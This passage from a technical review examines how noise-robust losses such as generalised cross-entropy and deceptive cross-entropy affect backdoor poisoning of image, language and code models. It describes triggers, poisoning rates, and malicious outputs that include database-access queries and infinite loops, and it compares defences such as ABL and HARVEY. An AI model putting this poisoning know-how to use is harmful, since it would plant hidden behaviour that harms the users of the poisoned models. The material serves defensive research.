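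Outside image classification, noise-robust losses can perform only slightly worse than cross-entropy on clean data, or even better. *Learning to Retrieve with Weakened Labels* (2025) compares losses for models that match questions to relevant texts. With no added noise, GCE scored 0.783 on the MS MARCO dataset and cross-entropy scored 0.762. On a second dataset, LCQuAD, GCE scored 0.914 and cross-entropy scored 0.932.

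### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to lower q as the number of classes grows. Staats and colleagues calculate q without training a model, by choosing the value that gives an untrained model the same average pull as a setting known to work. If each of the k classes starts with probability 1/k, this roughly means keeping k^(−q) constant, so q = 0.7 with 100 classes corresponds to q = 0.47 with 1,000. Their fuller calculation, which allows for random scores, gives 0.48. With that value, GCE's accuracy on WebVision rose from 13.3% to 64.9%, above that of cross-entropy.

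Mixing losses also works if one of them has a large gradient at the start of training, as the cross-entropy term does in SCE. NCE and MAE work well together, although each underfits CIFAR-100 badly by itself. NCE's gradient starts large and shrinks quickly as the model becomes confident, while MAE's starts small and peaks later, so the combination reaches 68.3%. The two-part BEF loss did not reduce clean-label accuracy in Hu and Ma's tests, scoring 71.9% on CIFAR-100 against 71.4% for cross-entropy. BEF also beats cross-entropy under noise, so a loss can be robust without underfitting.

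A third option is to shift the weight curve towards the samples' predicted probabilities, which Staats and colleagues do by adding a constant to the labelled class's score during training. With 100 classes the constant is 3.0, so a model that scores all classes equally gets the gradient for p = 0.17 instead of p = 0.01, and the MAE weight rises from 0.01 to 0.14. On clean CIFAR-100 this raised MAE's accuracy from 6.8% to 76.5%, slightly above cross-entropy. But with 40% symmetric noise it reached only 44.2%, below cross-entropy at 46.5% and far below GCE at 61.2%. A constant of 1.5 gave 74.8% on clean labels and 55.7% with noise.

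Ou and Zhang tested the same shift, which in their notation adds a constant to the log-odds, and compared it with multiplying the log-odds by a factor below 1. Both methods corrected most of the underfitting on clean CIFAR-100, where MAE's accuracy in these runs rose from 3.7% to about 69% with shifting and 71.0% with scaling. Under 40% symmetric noise, accuracy was at most 50% with shifting and 60.6% with scaling.

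The difference comes from how the losses weight samples. With Ou and Zhang's settings for clean data, shifted MAE gives a weight of 0.25 to a wrong label at p = 0.05 and only 0.0005 to a correct label at p = 0.99, while scaled MAE gives them 0.18 and 0.12. Shifting moves the peak of the weight curve onto poorly fitted samples, including those with wrong labels, and leaves the samples that the model has already learned with almost no influence. Scaling widens the curve, so those samples keep their influence. The comparison somewhat overstates how well both methods would work for a defender, because Ou and Zhang tuned the shift or scale separately for each noise level, which a defender would not know.

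Another option is to start with cross-entropy and switch to a robust loss later. *NLKI* (2025), which trains small models to answer questions about images, uses two passes of cross-entropy before changing to SCE or GCE. By then the label probabilities of many clean samples should have left the flat region. The drawback against poisoning is that cross-entropy does not down-weight the poisoned samples during those two passes.

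### The effect of the learning-rate schedule

The learning rate (step size) schedule determines how far a model gets along any of these curves. Ou and Zhang showed how much this matters in two experiments on MNIST with symmetric noise.

The first experiment used a constant learning rate and trained for much longer than usual. MAE, the loss with the strongest theoretical guarantee, eventually fitted the wrong labels, and its test accuracy fell as it does with cross-entropy. By then the correct labels had almost no influence on training, and the wrong ones dominated. This doesn't show up on a normal schedule because training ends first.

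In their second experiment, Ou and Zhang trained with cross-entropy and varied only the learning rate, which they held constant within each run. Both raising and lowering the rate made cross-entropy look robust. With a low rate, the model never fits the correct labels well enough for them to lose their influence on training. Ou and Zhang explain the high-rate result less directly, by citing earlier work on the regularising effect of large, noisy steps.

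MNIST is an easy dataset, and the size of these effects may not carry over to harder ones. Still, an experiment that compares two losses under one schedule partly measures how well the schedule suits each loss. Stopping training early can make a loss look robust because the model has not yet overfitted, or useless because the model has barely begun to learn.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained language model

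A language model's vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens. A model trained from scratch would start by giving the correct token a probability near p = 0.00001, where GCE with q = 0.7 has a weight of about 0.0003 and MAE about 0.00001. By the argument above, MAE should fail completely there. But most users fine-tune a pretrained model, which often gives the correct next token a high probability from the beginning. That starting probability depends much more on how well the model already performs the task than on the size of its vocabulary.

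Li and colleagues measured this in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, using the GCE formula on language models. Before fine-tuning, the average label probability was about 0.8 on mathematics, between 0.5 and 0.6 on medical questions, and about 0.01 for most models on puzzles that ask them to draw a word in large letters made of keyboard characters. They then fine-tuned the models with cross-entropy and with −p, the negative of the label probability, which trains like MAE.

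| Task and model | Average starting p | CE | −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over several tests for mathematics and medicine. The puzzle result looks like a repeat of the CIFAR-100 failure. On a looser measure of similarity between the answer and the right word, the model trained with −p scored 10, far below its 45 before any fine-tuning. The best GCE exponent for the puzzles was 0.1, the smallest tried, and results got worse quickly as the exponent approached 1.

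Puzzles of this kind are an extreme case, but the same thing happened less severely with seven languages that the models barely knew, including Yoruba and Nepali. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B raised its average score from 7.1% to 16.1% with cross-entropy, but only to 11.5% with −p. Results also varied with model size. On general instructions, a judge comparing answers preferred the −p version 41% of the time for a 3-billion-parameter model and 57% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

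The most relevant test of −p on clean data uses OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with reliable labels. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 95.0% accuracy with cross-entropy and 93.4% with −p, while the 7-billion-parameter model reached 91.0% and 86.2%. −p did worse even though both models could already answer more than 80% of the questions, and the gap was larger for the weaker model. When Li and colleagues added some wrong labels, cross-entropy fell to 27% on both models, while −p stayed at 91.6% and 85.0%. Such a large drop is surprising because they describe the added noise as small, and the experiment would be worth repeating at several noise rates before anyone relies on the result.

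The average probability can also be high even when many tokens have low probabilities. On the mathematics data, between 19% and 27% of the tokens started with a probability of 0.55 or less. Ignoring unlikely tokens did no harm there. Cross-entropy restricted to tokens with p of at least 0.2 scored 32.0%, almost as high as −p. But if fine-tuning is meant to teach a model something it does not expect, such as a new fact or an unusual format, the model has to learn it from the unlikely tokens.

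Pretraining can give the labels of some samples a starting probability even lower than 1/k. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that pretrained image-and-text models make very sharp predictions, so a sample whose label disagrees with the prediction gets a large gradient under cross-entropy. Its remedy suppresses that gradient, which helps when the label is wrong. But if the model is confidently mistaken and gives the correct label p = 0.001, GCE has a weight of 0.008, compared with 0.18 for an untrained ten-class model, so the correct label does little to fix the mistake.

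Li and colleagues suggest measuring the label probabilities on the training data before choosing a loss. This takes one pass through the data and requires no training or clean reference set. However, the measurement does not distinguish unlikely labels that are wrong from those that are correct but new to the model.

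## Why a backdoor differs from random label noise

Random labelling errors share no pattern. In backdoor poisoning, the mislabelled samples all have the same trigger and the same wrong label, so a model can learn to predict that label from the trigger. The guarantee behind noise-robust losses therefore no longer holds. The shared pattern may also make poisoned samples among the easiest in the dataset to fit, in which case a loss that favours well-fitted samples will favour them.

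### The noise rate among triggered inputs

Ghosh and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the example of the 10,000 photographs, even though only 5% of the labels are wrong, far below the theorem's 90% limit. The theorem applies only if every photograph has the same chance of a wrong label. Here the chance is zero for a dog without the white square and 100% for a dog with it, and the wrong label is always "truck". The version for class-dependent noise doesn't apply either, because it requires the correct label to be the most common one. For a dog with the square, the expected loss is the loss for "truck", so cross-entropy, GCE and MAE all reach their minimum when the model gives "truck" a probability of 1.

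Some attackers also add the trigger to samples from the target class. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) uses an attack that adds the trigger to 10% of every class and gives all these samples the target label. With ten equal classes, a tenth of the triggered samples are correctly labelled, so the noise rate among them is 90%. Cover samples would lower this rate further.

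The same paper's clean-label attack changes 10% of the target class, or 1% of a dataset with ten equal classes. No label is wrong, so the theorem holds trivially, but the model can still learn the backdoor. The theorem compares models by clean risk, their average loss on ordinary inputs, which don't contain the trigger. A model that classifies every image with a white square as a truck can have the same clean risk as a model without a backdoor. So even a theorem that covered this kind of noise would not rule out a backdoor.

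A lower share of bad data isn't always safer. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote number sequences for a user called Michael. A student model fine-tuned on a few thousand of these sequences still answered in English. After fine-tuning on the same sequences mixed with clean ones for other users, it answered in German whenever the prompt contained "Michael" and in English for other names. One possible reason is that the name became informative only once the data included prompts without it.

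### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, explain how a model can learn a backdoor at no cost to its ordinary task. Their simplest case is a linear classifier that predicts one of two classes from the sign of w · x. Suppose the clean inputs vary only along some of the available directions, and w lies within those. The attacker picks a trigger η at right angles to all of them and adds it to the input. If training changes the weights from w to w + cη, the scores become

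clean input: (w + cη) · x = w · x

triggered input: (w + cη) · (x + η) = w · x + c‖η‖²

The score of a clean input does not change. With a large enough c, every triggered input gets a positive score, regardless of its other content. The model now contains one classifier for clean inputs and another for triggered inputs, and clean accuracy measures only the first.

If the input space has many more dimensions than the clean data uses, a random direction works as a trigger with high probability, so the attacker doesn't need to know the data. The number of poisoned samples the proof requires depends on the complexity of the model and the intended attack success rate, but not on the number of clean samples, so the poisoning rate can shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents fit this pattern, although a large language model is very different from a linear classifier.

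Manoj and Blum define memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in any way without changing its predictions on ordinary data. They also give examples of learning problems without this capacity, where backdoor attacks fail.

Their proofs assume a learner that minimises the number of training errors, but the point extends to the losses discussed here. A network with enough capacity can give all 10,000 written labels a probability near 1, including the 500 false ones. Cross-entropy, GCE and MAE are then all close to zero, so changing the loss does not remove the backdoored solution. A different loss can still change the path that training takes, where the order in which the model fits the samples matters.

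### Image classifiers that learn the trigger first

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn, trained a network from scratch with cross-entropy, and plotted the average loss on clean and poisoned images separately. In all nine cases, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. For six attacks, it was almost zero after two passes. These six included one of the two clean-label attacks, so the pattern does not depend on false labels. The loss on poisoned images fell faster for stronger attacks and at higher poisoning rates. Li and colleagues consider this a basic weakness of backdoors, because a trigger that is hard to learn would need many more poisoned samples to work.

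Their defence, ABL, uses this speed to find some of the poison. For the first 20 passes it replaces the cross-entropy ℓ of each sample with

sign(ℓ − 0.5) · ℓ

A cross-entropy of 0.5 corresponds to a label probability of about 0.61. Once a sample's loss falls below 0.5, the sign of its loss term flips and training pushes the loss back up. The loss on clean images then tends to stay near the threshold, while the loss on poisoned images falls much faster and gets well below it. After 20 passes through the training data, ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss.

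ABL needs the threshold to isolate poisoned images reliably. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, all the isolated images were poisoned when ABL used the threshold. Without it, only 26% were, compared with the 10% that random selection would give. By the twentieth pass, ordinary training has fitted many clean images as well as the poisoned ones, so the early gap in average loss is a poor guide to individual images later on.

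Removing the isolated 1% does not get rid of the backdoor, because about 9% of the data is still poisoned. When Li and colleagues retrained a model from scratch without the isolated images, the ASR stayed at 100%. ABL instead uses the isolated images to unlearn the backdoor. It trains normally for another 60 passes, then spends 20 passes lowering the loss on the rest of the data while raising it on the isolated images. Because the isolated images all share a trigger and a target label, a few hundred of them can break the link between the two. In the patch-trigger test, this cut the ASR from 100% to 3%.

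Averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the ASR from 97.7% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 83.6% for the undefended models and 89.1% for a model trained on clean data. ABL did worst against an attack whose trigger mixes features from existing classes, where the ASR was 29.8%. It still worked at a poisoning rate of 50%, with an ASR between 5% and 27% for the four attacks tested.

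A later comparison, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025), tested ABL against six attacks, with less favourable results. On CIFAR-10 with a larger network, ASR averaged 11.2% but was 55.8% for an attack that slightly warps the image. Clean accuracy fell from 93.7% without a defence to 88.5% with ABL. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, ABL stopped five of the attacks but failed completely against the sixth, which blends a second image into the whole picture. Clean accuracy there fell by almost ten points. According to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), several later defences refine ABL's approach, for example by isolating fewer clean samples by mistake.

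### Language models that learn the task first

Zhu, Qin and colleagues, in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), found the opposite order, with clean accuracy rising before the ASR. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on poisoned text classification data. In one test, the model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger was a meaningless word such as "cf" or "mn". Early in training, the model's internal representations of negative reviews with the trigger overlapped almost completely with those of ordinary negative reviews. Later, the representations of reviews with the trigger formed four separate clusters, one for each trigger word.

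Zhu and colleagues' defence is to confine training to what they call the moderate-fitting stage, the period before the model learns the trigger. They tried making fewer passes over the data, lowering the learning rate, and training only a small set of parameters through a narrow bottleneck, which limits how much the model can change. The table shows one result on the film reviews for each restriction, in percent.

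| Trigger | Restriction | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless word | Bottleneck width cut from 32 to 4 | 94.5 → 93.7 | 97.2 → 8.1 |
| Added sentence | Passes cut from 15 to 1 | 94.6 → 90.8 | 100.0 → 35.2 |
| Biblical style | Learning rate cut from 0.00002 to 0.0000005 | 94.2 → 91.8 | 86.2 → 42.2 |

The restrictions work very well against single-word triggers but only partly against sentence and style triggers. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether models learn patterns other than backdoors later than the main task, by training one model on a mix of 464 news articles and 6,920 film reviews. As they tightened the bottleneck, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.2% on the reviews and from 95.4% to 71.2% on the news. A model can therefore learn a rare pattern late even when nobody has planted it. Yang and colleagues describe code models as also learning the task before the trigger.

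### What might explain the difference

Zhu and colleagues point to pretraining and the learning rate. Li and colleagues trained their networks from scratch with a learning rate of 0.1, whereas Zhu and colleagues took an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and fine-tuned it on poisoned CIFAR-10 with a rate of 0.0005. With a patch trigger, this model mostly learned the ordinary task during the first few passes over the data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the task is easier for a pretrained model to learn because the model already extracts the necessary features. However, the two studies differ in both starting point and learning rate, so comparing them can't show how much each contributes.

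The type of trigger also matters. In the same pretrained image classifier, neither fewer passes nor a lower learning rate stopped a trigger blended into the whole image. In text, a trigger that changes a sentence's grammatical structure was harder to suppress than an inserted word. At a 10% poisoning rate and with the narrowest bottleneck, the ASR was 42.1% for the grammatical trigger and 11.6% for the word. Zhu and colleagues think that changing the whole input makes a trigger easier to learn. That cannot be a general rule, because one of the slower attacks in Li and colleagues' tests lays a wave pattern over the entire image. However, it is also a clean-label attack, which may be why it was slow.

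In both studies, models learned the trigger more readily at a higher poisoning rate. Doubling the rate for the grammatical trigger from 10% to 20% raised the ASR to 65.9%. But the rate can't explain the whole disagreement, because at 10% the image classifiers learned the patch trigger quickly, while the restricted language model hardly learned the word trigger at all. The layer examined may also matter. Tang and colleagues base their honeypot defence on the idea that the lower layers of a pretrained language model pick up the trigger more readily than the task.

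Research on dataset bias offers a more general explanation. A dataset is biased when an irrelevant feature predicts the label for most samples, as a water background might predict "boat". In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that each digit nearly always had its own colour. A model trained to recognise these digits relied on colour, and was only 50.3% accurate when colour and digit no longer matched, compared with 96.4% for a model trained on unbiased data. When the task was to name the colour instead, the link to the digits did no harm and accuracy was 99.97%. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model takes a shortcut only if it is easier to learn than the task, and that the model then learns the shortcut first.

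For backdoors, this would mean that whether a model learns the trigger or the task first depends on which is easier given what it already knows. A network with random parameters learns to detect a white square more easily than to recognise a truck. For a model already trained on a great deal of text, telling good reviews from bad ones may be easier than noticing a rare word that appears in a tenth of them. This is an inference from separate studies with different models, data and triggers, and pretraining doesn't always put the task first. In *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) used a pretrained network to detect pneumonia in images from two sources. The network quickly learned to tell the sources apart, because 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one source and 90% of the healthy cases from the other.

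### How the order changes the effect of GCE

Because GCE adds a factor of p^q to each sample's weight, switching to it from cross-entropy multiplies the pull of a poisoned sample, relative to that of a clean one, by

(p of the poisoned sample / p of the clean sample)^q

If the model has learned the trigger first, a poisoned sample might have p = 0.9 and a clean one p = 0.2. With q = 0.7, the poisoned sample's relative pull then rises by a factor of 4.5^0.7, or about 2.9. If the two values are swapped, it falls by the same factor. The table gives the pull of one poisoned sample divided by the pull of one clean sample in four situations.

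| Poisoned p | Clean p | CE | GCE, q = 0.7 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 1.19 | 1.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 9.5 | 1.3 | 0.53 |

At p = 0.9 the poisoned sample still pulls less than the clean one under every loss, because the model has almost finished fitting it. The danger is greater earlier, when the model has half learned the trigger. A clean sample at p = 0.2 then pulls more than a poisoned one at p = 0.5 under cross-entropy, but less under GCE and MAE. At these values of p, the 500 poisoned images in the photograph example would supply 3.2% of the total pull with cross-entropy, 5.9% with GCE and 7.6% with MAE.

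When the model learns the task first, the robust losses work as intended, but their protection is less stable against a backdoor than against random errors. A step that fits one poisoned photograph teaches the model something about the square, which raises p for the other 499 as well, whereas fitting one random error does little to raise p for the others. Under GCE, the influence of each poisoned photograph then grows until p reaches 0.41, where it is 2.7 times what it was at 0.05.

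These figures leave out the direction of the pulls, so they don't predict an ASR. Many attacks already succeed almost every time under cross-entropy, so a stronger backdoor may not raise the ASR. It would more likely be learned faster or succeed with fewer poisoned samples.

### Generalised cross-entropy as a way to learn shortcuts

Researchers who study dataset bias use GCE for this effect. Nam and colleagues train two networks together. They train one with GCE to make it rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible. They train the other with cross-entropy and give more weight to samples on which the first has a high loss, since the shortcut probably fails on these.

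On the coloured digits, with 99% of training images in the usual colour, a network trained with cross-entropy classified about half of the unusually coloured images correctly. The GCE network did hardly better than random guessing on them, so it had learned the colours and almost nothing about the digits. This made it much more useful for finding the unusually coloured images, and with its help the other network reached 74.0% accuracy on images whose colour and digit were unrelated. When Nam and colleagues replaced GCE with cross-entropy, the other network reached 49.9%, no better than ordinary training.

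Other studies confirm the effect. On the chest X-rays, Luo and colleagues found that GCE with q = 0.7 quickly fitted the images that matched the shortcut and left a much higher loss on the rest. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) reports that GCE works better than cross-entropy for training deliberately biased models, even when training is short. In *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (2024), Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues use GCE because cross-entropy starts to memorise the exceptions after a few passes through the data.

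Noise researchers want a loss that ignores exceptions because they expect the exceptions to be mislabelled. In a biased dataset the exceptions are correctly labelled, and the same loss makes the model fail by ignoring them. The comparison with backdoors is limited because the shortcut in these datasets works for 90% or more of the samples, while a trigger may appear in 5% or fewer. The bias experiments show that GCE strengthens whatever the model finds easy, but not how much it would strengthen such a rare pattern.

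Zhao and Wressnegger provide evidence from actual poison, though they use robust losses to sort data, not to train the final model. They retested DBD, a 2022 defence that treats poisoned samples as label noise and keeps the half of the data with the lowest symmetric cross-entropy as clean. On Tiny-ImageNet, that half contained nearly all the poison in each of six attacks. For five of them, sorting raised the poisoning rate from 10% to 19–20%, and the final model had an ASR of 100% every time. On CIFAR-10 the results were mixed, and with the larger network the discarded half contained 42–86% of the poison.

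Their own defence, HARVEY, reverses the assumption that poisoned samples have high loss and treats low-loss samples as suspect. It repeatedly trains a model on the most suspicious samples and makes it unlearn the others, until the model has learned the backdoor far better than the task. It measures suspicion with reverse cross-entropy, which is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the sample's label. A threshold halfway along the range therefore always means p = 0.5. After a further step that recovers clean images of the target class, HARVEY trains a new model on the remaining samples. The attack success rate stayed below 2% in all tests on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and average clean accuracy was within one percentage point of undefended training. HARVEY depends on the model learning the trigger early. In a language model that learns the task first, the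 samples with the lowest loss would be mostly clean, so the same procedure could discard clean data and keep the poisoned samples.

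## Noise-robust losses tested against backdoors

Language models for code learn their task before they learn a trigger, so a loss that gives little weight to surprising labels has a good chance of protecting them. Yang and colleagues tested this by training five code models on poisoned data with cross-entropy, with two existing robust losses and with a new one, deceptive cross-entropy (DeCE). Other researchers use robust losses only to sort the data, then train the final model with ordinary cross-entropy on the examples that look clean.

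### How deceptive cross-entropy works

When Yang and colleagues trained models with cross-entropy on a small poisoned dataset of Python programs, the attack success rate (ASR) started low and jumped to nearly 90% by the third of 20 epochs. The quality of the output on clean inputs hardly changed. They describe this as overfitting to the trigger and attribute it to cross-entropy's unbounded gradient, although the gradient with respect to the model's logits is bounded.

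DeCE alters both the label and the prediction before comparing them. Let t_i be 1 for the token in the training data and 0 for every other token in a vocabulary of V tokens. DeCE first smooths the label:

t′_i = (1 − ε) · t_i + ε/V

With ε = 0.1, the target for the labelled token drops from 1 to about 0.9. DeCE then blends the model's prediction with the smoothed label:

p′_i = a · p_i + (1 − a) · t′_i, where a = α^(number of the pass)

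The loss is −Σ t′_i log p′_i, averaged over the tokens. Yang and colleagues usually set α to 0.99, so a falls from 0.99 in the first pass to 0.82 in the twentieth. The blended prediction always gives the label some probability, whatever the model predicts, so without smoothing the loss for a token could be at most −log(1 − a), which is 4.6 in the first pass and 1.7 in the twentieth.

The implicit weight shows what this does to training. Leaving out the smoothing again, the blended probability of the labelled token is ap + 1 − a, and the weight is

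a · p(1 − p) / (a · p + 1 − a)

At a = 1, this equals the cross-entropy weight, 1 − p. As a gets smaller, it approaches a · p(1 − p), which is the MAE weight multiplied by a.

| Label probability p | CE | DeCE, pass 1 | DeCE, pass 20 | GCE, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.090 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.790 | 0.174 | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.346 | 0.308 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.093 |

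DeCE is close to cross-entropy at the start of training, except for very unlikely tokens, and close to GCE by the end. This should limit underfitting, because the model learns most of the task while the gradients are still large.

Yang and colleagues added label smoothing to stop the gradients from vanishing as a falls, and reported that output quality dropped to zero without it. The weights above don't predict a complete failure, so smoothing may do more than the weights account for. A higher α improved the output on clean inputs but also raised the ASR.

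### Results on code models

Yang and colleagues used three datasets. Two of them, Lyra and Pisces, each have 1,600 training samples that pair a description with Python or Java code containing a database query. Their triggers were the tag "bb" inserted once or three times, or a description rewritten in a fixed grammatical form. The malicious output was a query that gives an attacker access to the database. The third, Bugs2Fix, has 46,680 pairs of faulty and repaired Java code. Its trigger was a function name, a useless line of code or a set of altered variable names, and the malicious output contained an infinite loop.

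The experiments compared the defences at poisoning rates of 5% on the two small datasets (80 samples) and 1% on Bugs2Fix (about 470). The five models had 125 to 350 million parameters. Two of the rival defences are not loss functions. The moderate-fitting method of Zhu and colleagues restricts training, and BKI removes samples that contain suspicious keywords, then retrains the model.

The table averages the 45 results for each defence (five models, three datasets and three triggers per dataset). BLEU measures how much the code generated from clean inputs overlaps with a reference solution, from 0 to 100.

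| Training method | BLEU | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CE, no defence | 65.7 | 82.0 |
| GCE | 64.3 | 6.5 |
| In-trust loss | 62.4 | 74.0 |
| Moderate-fitting | 56.8 | 23.7 |
| BKI | 63.0 | 70.0 |
| DeCE | 65.9 | 0.0 |

Models trained with cross-entropy on unpoisoned data averaged 67.1 BLEU. DeCE came within about a point of that score, and its ASR never exceeded 0.05%.

GCE also did well, with an ASR below 10% in 40 of the 45 tests, as expected from the order of learning. By contrast, the honeypot defence of Tang and colleagues deliberately trains a small helper model to learn the backdoor, and GCE helps it do so. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.7 made the helper learn the poisoned samples faster and increased its loss on clean ones.

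GCE's failures were severe, however. When the trigger was a useless line of code, two CodeT5-family models had ASRs of 91% and 96% with GCE. Moderate-fitting failed in the same two cases, which may mean that these models learned the trigger unusually early. GCE also underfitted in some cases. When the trigger was a single tag, CodeT5 scored 57.0 BLEU on Lyra with GCE and 74.7 with cross-entropy.

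The implicit weights do not explain why DeCE succeeded where GCE failed. Yang and colleagues trained on Bugs2Fix for only two passes, so a was never below 0.98. With a that high, DeCE gives unlikely tokens more weight than GCE with q = 0.7 does, unless their probability is below a few millionths. DeCE's label smoothing may have made the difference, or GCE may have had an unsuitable q. Yang and colleagues do not report the value they used.

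Chance may also have affected the results, because each model was trained with a single random seed. On Lyra, CodeBERT's BLEU under cross-entropy was 59.0 at a poisoning rate of 1%, 45.4 at 2% and 55.8 at 5%. Poisoning alone is unlikely to cause such an irregular pattern, so differences of a few points on the small datasets mean little. The fall in ASR from 82% to zero is far too large and consistent to be noise. But Lyra and Pisces have only 200 test samples each, so an observed ASR of zero is compatible with a true ASR of about 1.5%.

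In further tests by the same researchers on Lyra, DeCE reduced the ASR of three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters from over 90% to zero, and BLEU fell by less than a point. It also reduced the ASR to zero on two classification tasks, detecting badly designed code and comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut. On a larger dataset of 15,800 samples, the ASR was at most 2.8%. With DeCE, the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama solved 31.7% of the problems in a standard programming test, compared with 26.8% for the undefended poisoned model and 32.9% for a model trained on clean data. The article gives three different poisoning rates for this experiment (1%, 5% and 10%).

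### In-trust loss and misplaced trust

In-trust loss, short for incomplete trust, hardly reduced the average ASR. Huang and colleagues designed it for named entity recognition, in which a model marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Human annotators make mistakes in this task. In one widely used dataset, for example, the football club Manchester United is labelled as a location. The loss has two terms:

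In-trust = α · CRF + β · D

D = −Σ p_i log(δ · p_i + (1 − δ) · t_i)

The CRF (conditional random field) loss is a standard loss for labelling whole sentences and, like cross-entropy, it treats every label as correct. In the second term, D, the trust parameter δ sets how much the model relies on its own prediction p_i instead of the label t_i. At δ = 0, D is reverse cross-entropy. At δ = 1, D no longer depends on the label and is the entropy of the prediction, so minimising it makes the model more confident in whatever it already predicts.

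In between, taking two classes as an example, D always pulls the model towards the label if δ is below about 0.27. At δ = 0.5, it pulls towards the label when p is above 0.35 and away from it when p is lower. At δ = 0.7, the turning point is 0.46. Pushing the model away from an unlikely label is useful if the label is wrong, but it also stops the model from learning correct labels to which it gives a low probability. Once a model has half learned a backdoor, D pulls it towards the attacker's label as well.

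Huang and colleagues found the best δ to be 0.5 on a fairly clean set of news stories and 0.7 on noisier social media posts, although no value from 0.1 to 0.9 changed the score by more than about two points. The other settings matter far more. With δ = 0.5 and β = 1, reducing α from 0.9 to 0.5 lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on the news stories from 91.7% to 56.2%, and reducing it to 0.1 lowered the score to 27.8%. At α = 0.1 in the two-class case, a correct label at p = 0.2 pulls with a strength of only about 0.01, compared with 0.8 under cross-entropy, so training almost stops. The exact α at which performance collapses is uncertain, because a second table in the same paper gives 91.7% for α = 0.6 and β = 0.9, while the first gives 74.1% for α = 0.6 and β = 1.

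A large α avoids this collapse but gives little protection. If cross-entropy replaces the CRF loss and both terms have weight 1, cross-entropy pulls the model toward a wrong label at p = 0.05 with strength 0.95, while D opposes it with a strength of only 0.04.

Yang and colleagues' results fit both problems. In the 12 tests that paired the two weakest models with the two small datasets, In-trust reduced the average ASR from 46% to 14%, but BLEU fell from 54 to 41, which Yang and colleagues attribute to misjudged trust in clean samples. In the other 33 tests, In-trust had practically no effect. The average ASR was 96%, compared with 95% without a defence.

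In-trust also assumes that a model's early predictions are more reliable than wrong labels. *NoiseBench* (2024) tested this kind of method on six types of real labelling error in news text and found that language models memorised the errors immediately. If a model learns the errors from the start, its own predictions are of little help in correcting them.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Loss, the Silver Bullet Targeting Backdoor Attacks*, add a loss that makes the model's predictions less certain, to counteract cross-entropy's fitting of poisoned samples. They report much lower attack success rates on text classification. In-trust with a high δ instead makes predictions more certain, which is harmful if the model is certain about the trigger.

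### A stealthier attack on DeCE

*GUARD* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested DeCE against the SABER attack on a model that writes reasoning steps for a separate code generator. SABER puts bold-text markers around words in the request, and the backdoored model then changes an operator in its reasoning, such as a plus to a minus.

DeCE hardly reduced the ASR at a poisoning rate of 6%, from 81.0% to 76.2% on one test set and from 72.7% to 68.2% on another. At 4%, the ASR fell from 52.4% to 38.1% on the first and did not change on the second. All these percentages are multiples of 1/21 or 1/22, so Jin and colleagues probably used only 21 or 22 triggered inputs per test set. If so, DeCE stopped only one attack on each test set at the higher poisoning rate.

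BLEU fell from 46–49 to below 17, far more than in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The reasoning may not have become much worse, though. A second measure, which counts synonyms as matches, fell only from about 38 to 33, and the code generators solved at least as many problems as with the undefended model's reasoning.

Jin and colleagues attribute the failure to the stealthiness of the attack. The way DeCE weights tokens suggests a more specific reason. A malicious database query may begin with a token to which the model gives almost no probability, and DeCE suppresses such tokens from the first pass. A changed operator is much more probable. If the model gives it p = 0.05, it still has about half as much influence on training in the fifth and last pass as it would under cross-entropy. This explanation is untested. Jin and colleagues were also comparing DeCE with their own defence, which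 reduced the ASR to between 18% and 36%, and they do not report tuning DeCE for this task.

### Sorting samples by their loss

A robust loss can also be used as a score to separate poisoned samples from clean ones. Two earlier defences, including DBD, use symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) this way. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) instead uses SCE in a two-model defence to limit the harm from false labels. Zhao and Wressnegger concluded that the reverse cross-entropy (RCE) part of SCE separates poisoned from clean samples, while the cross-entropy part makes the separation less clear.

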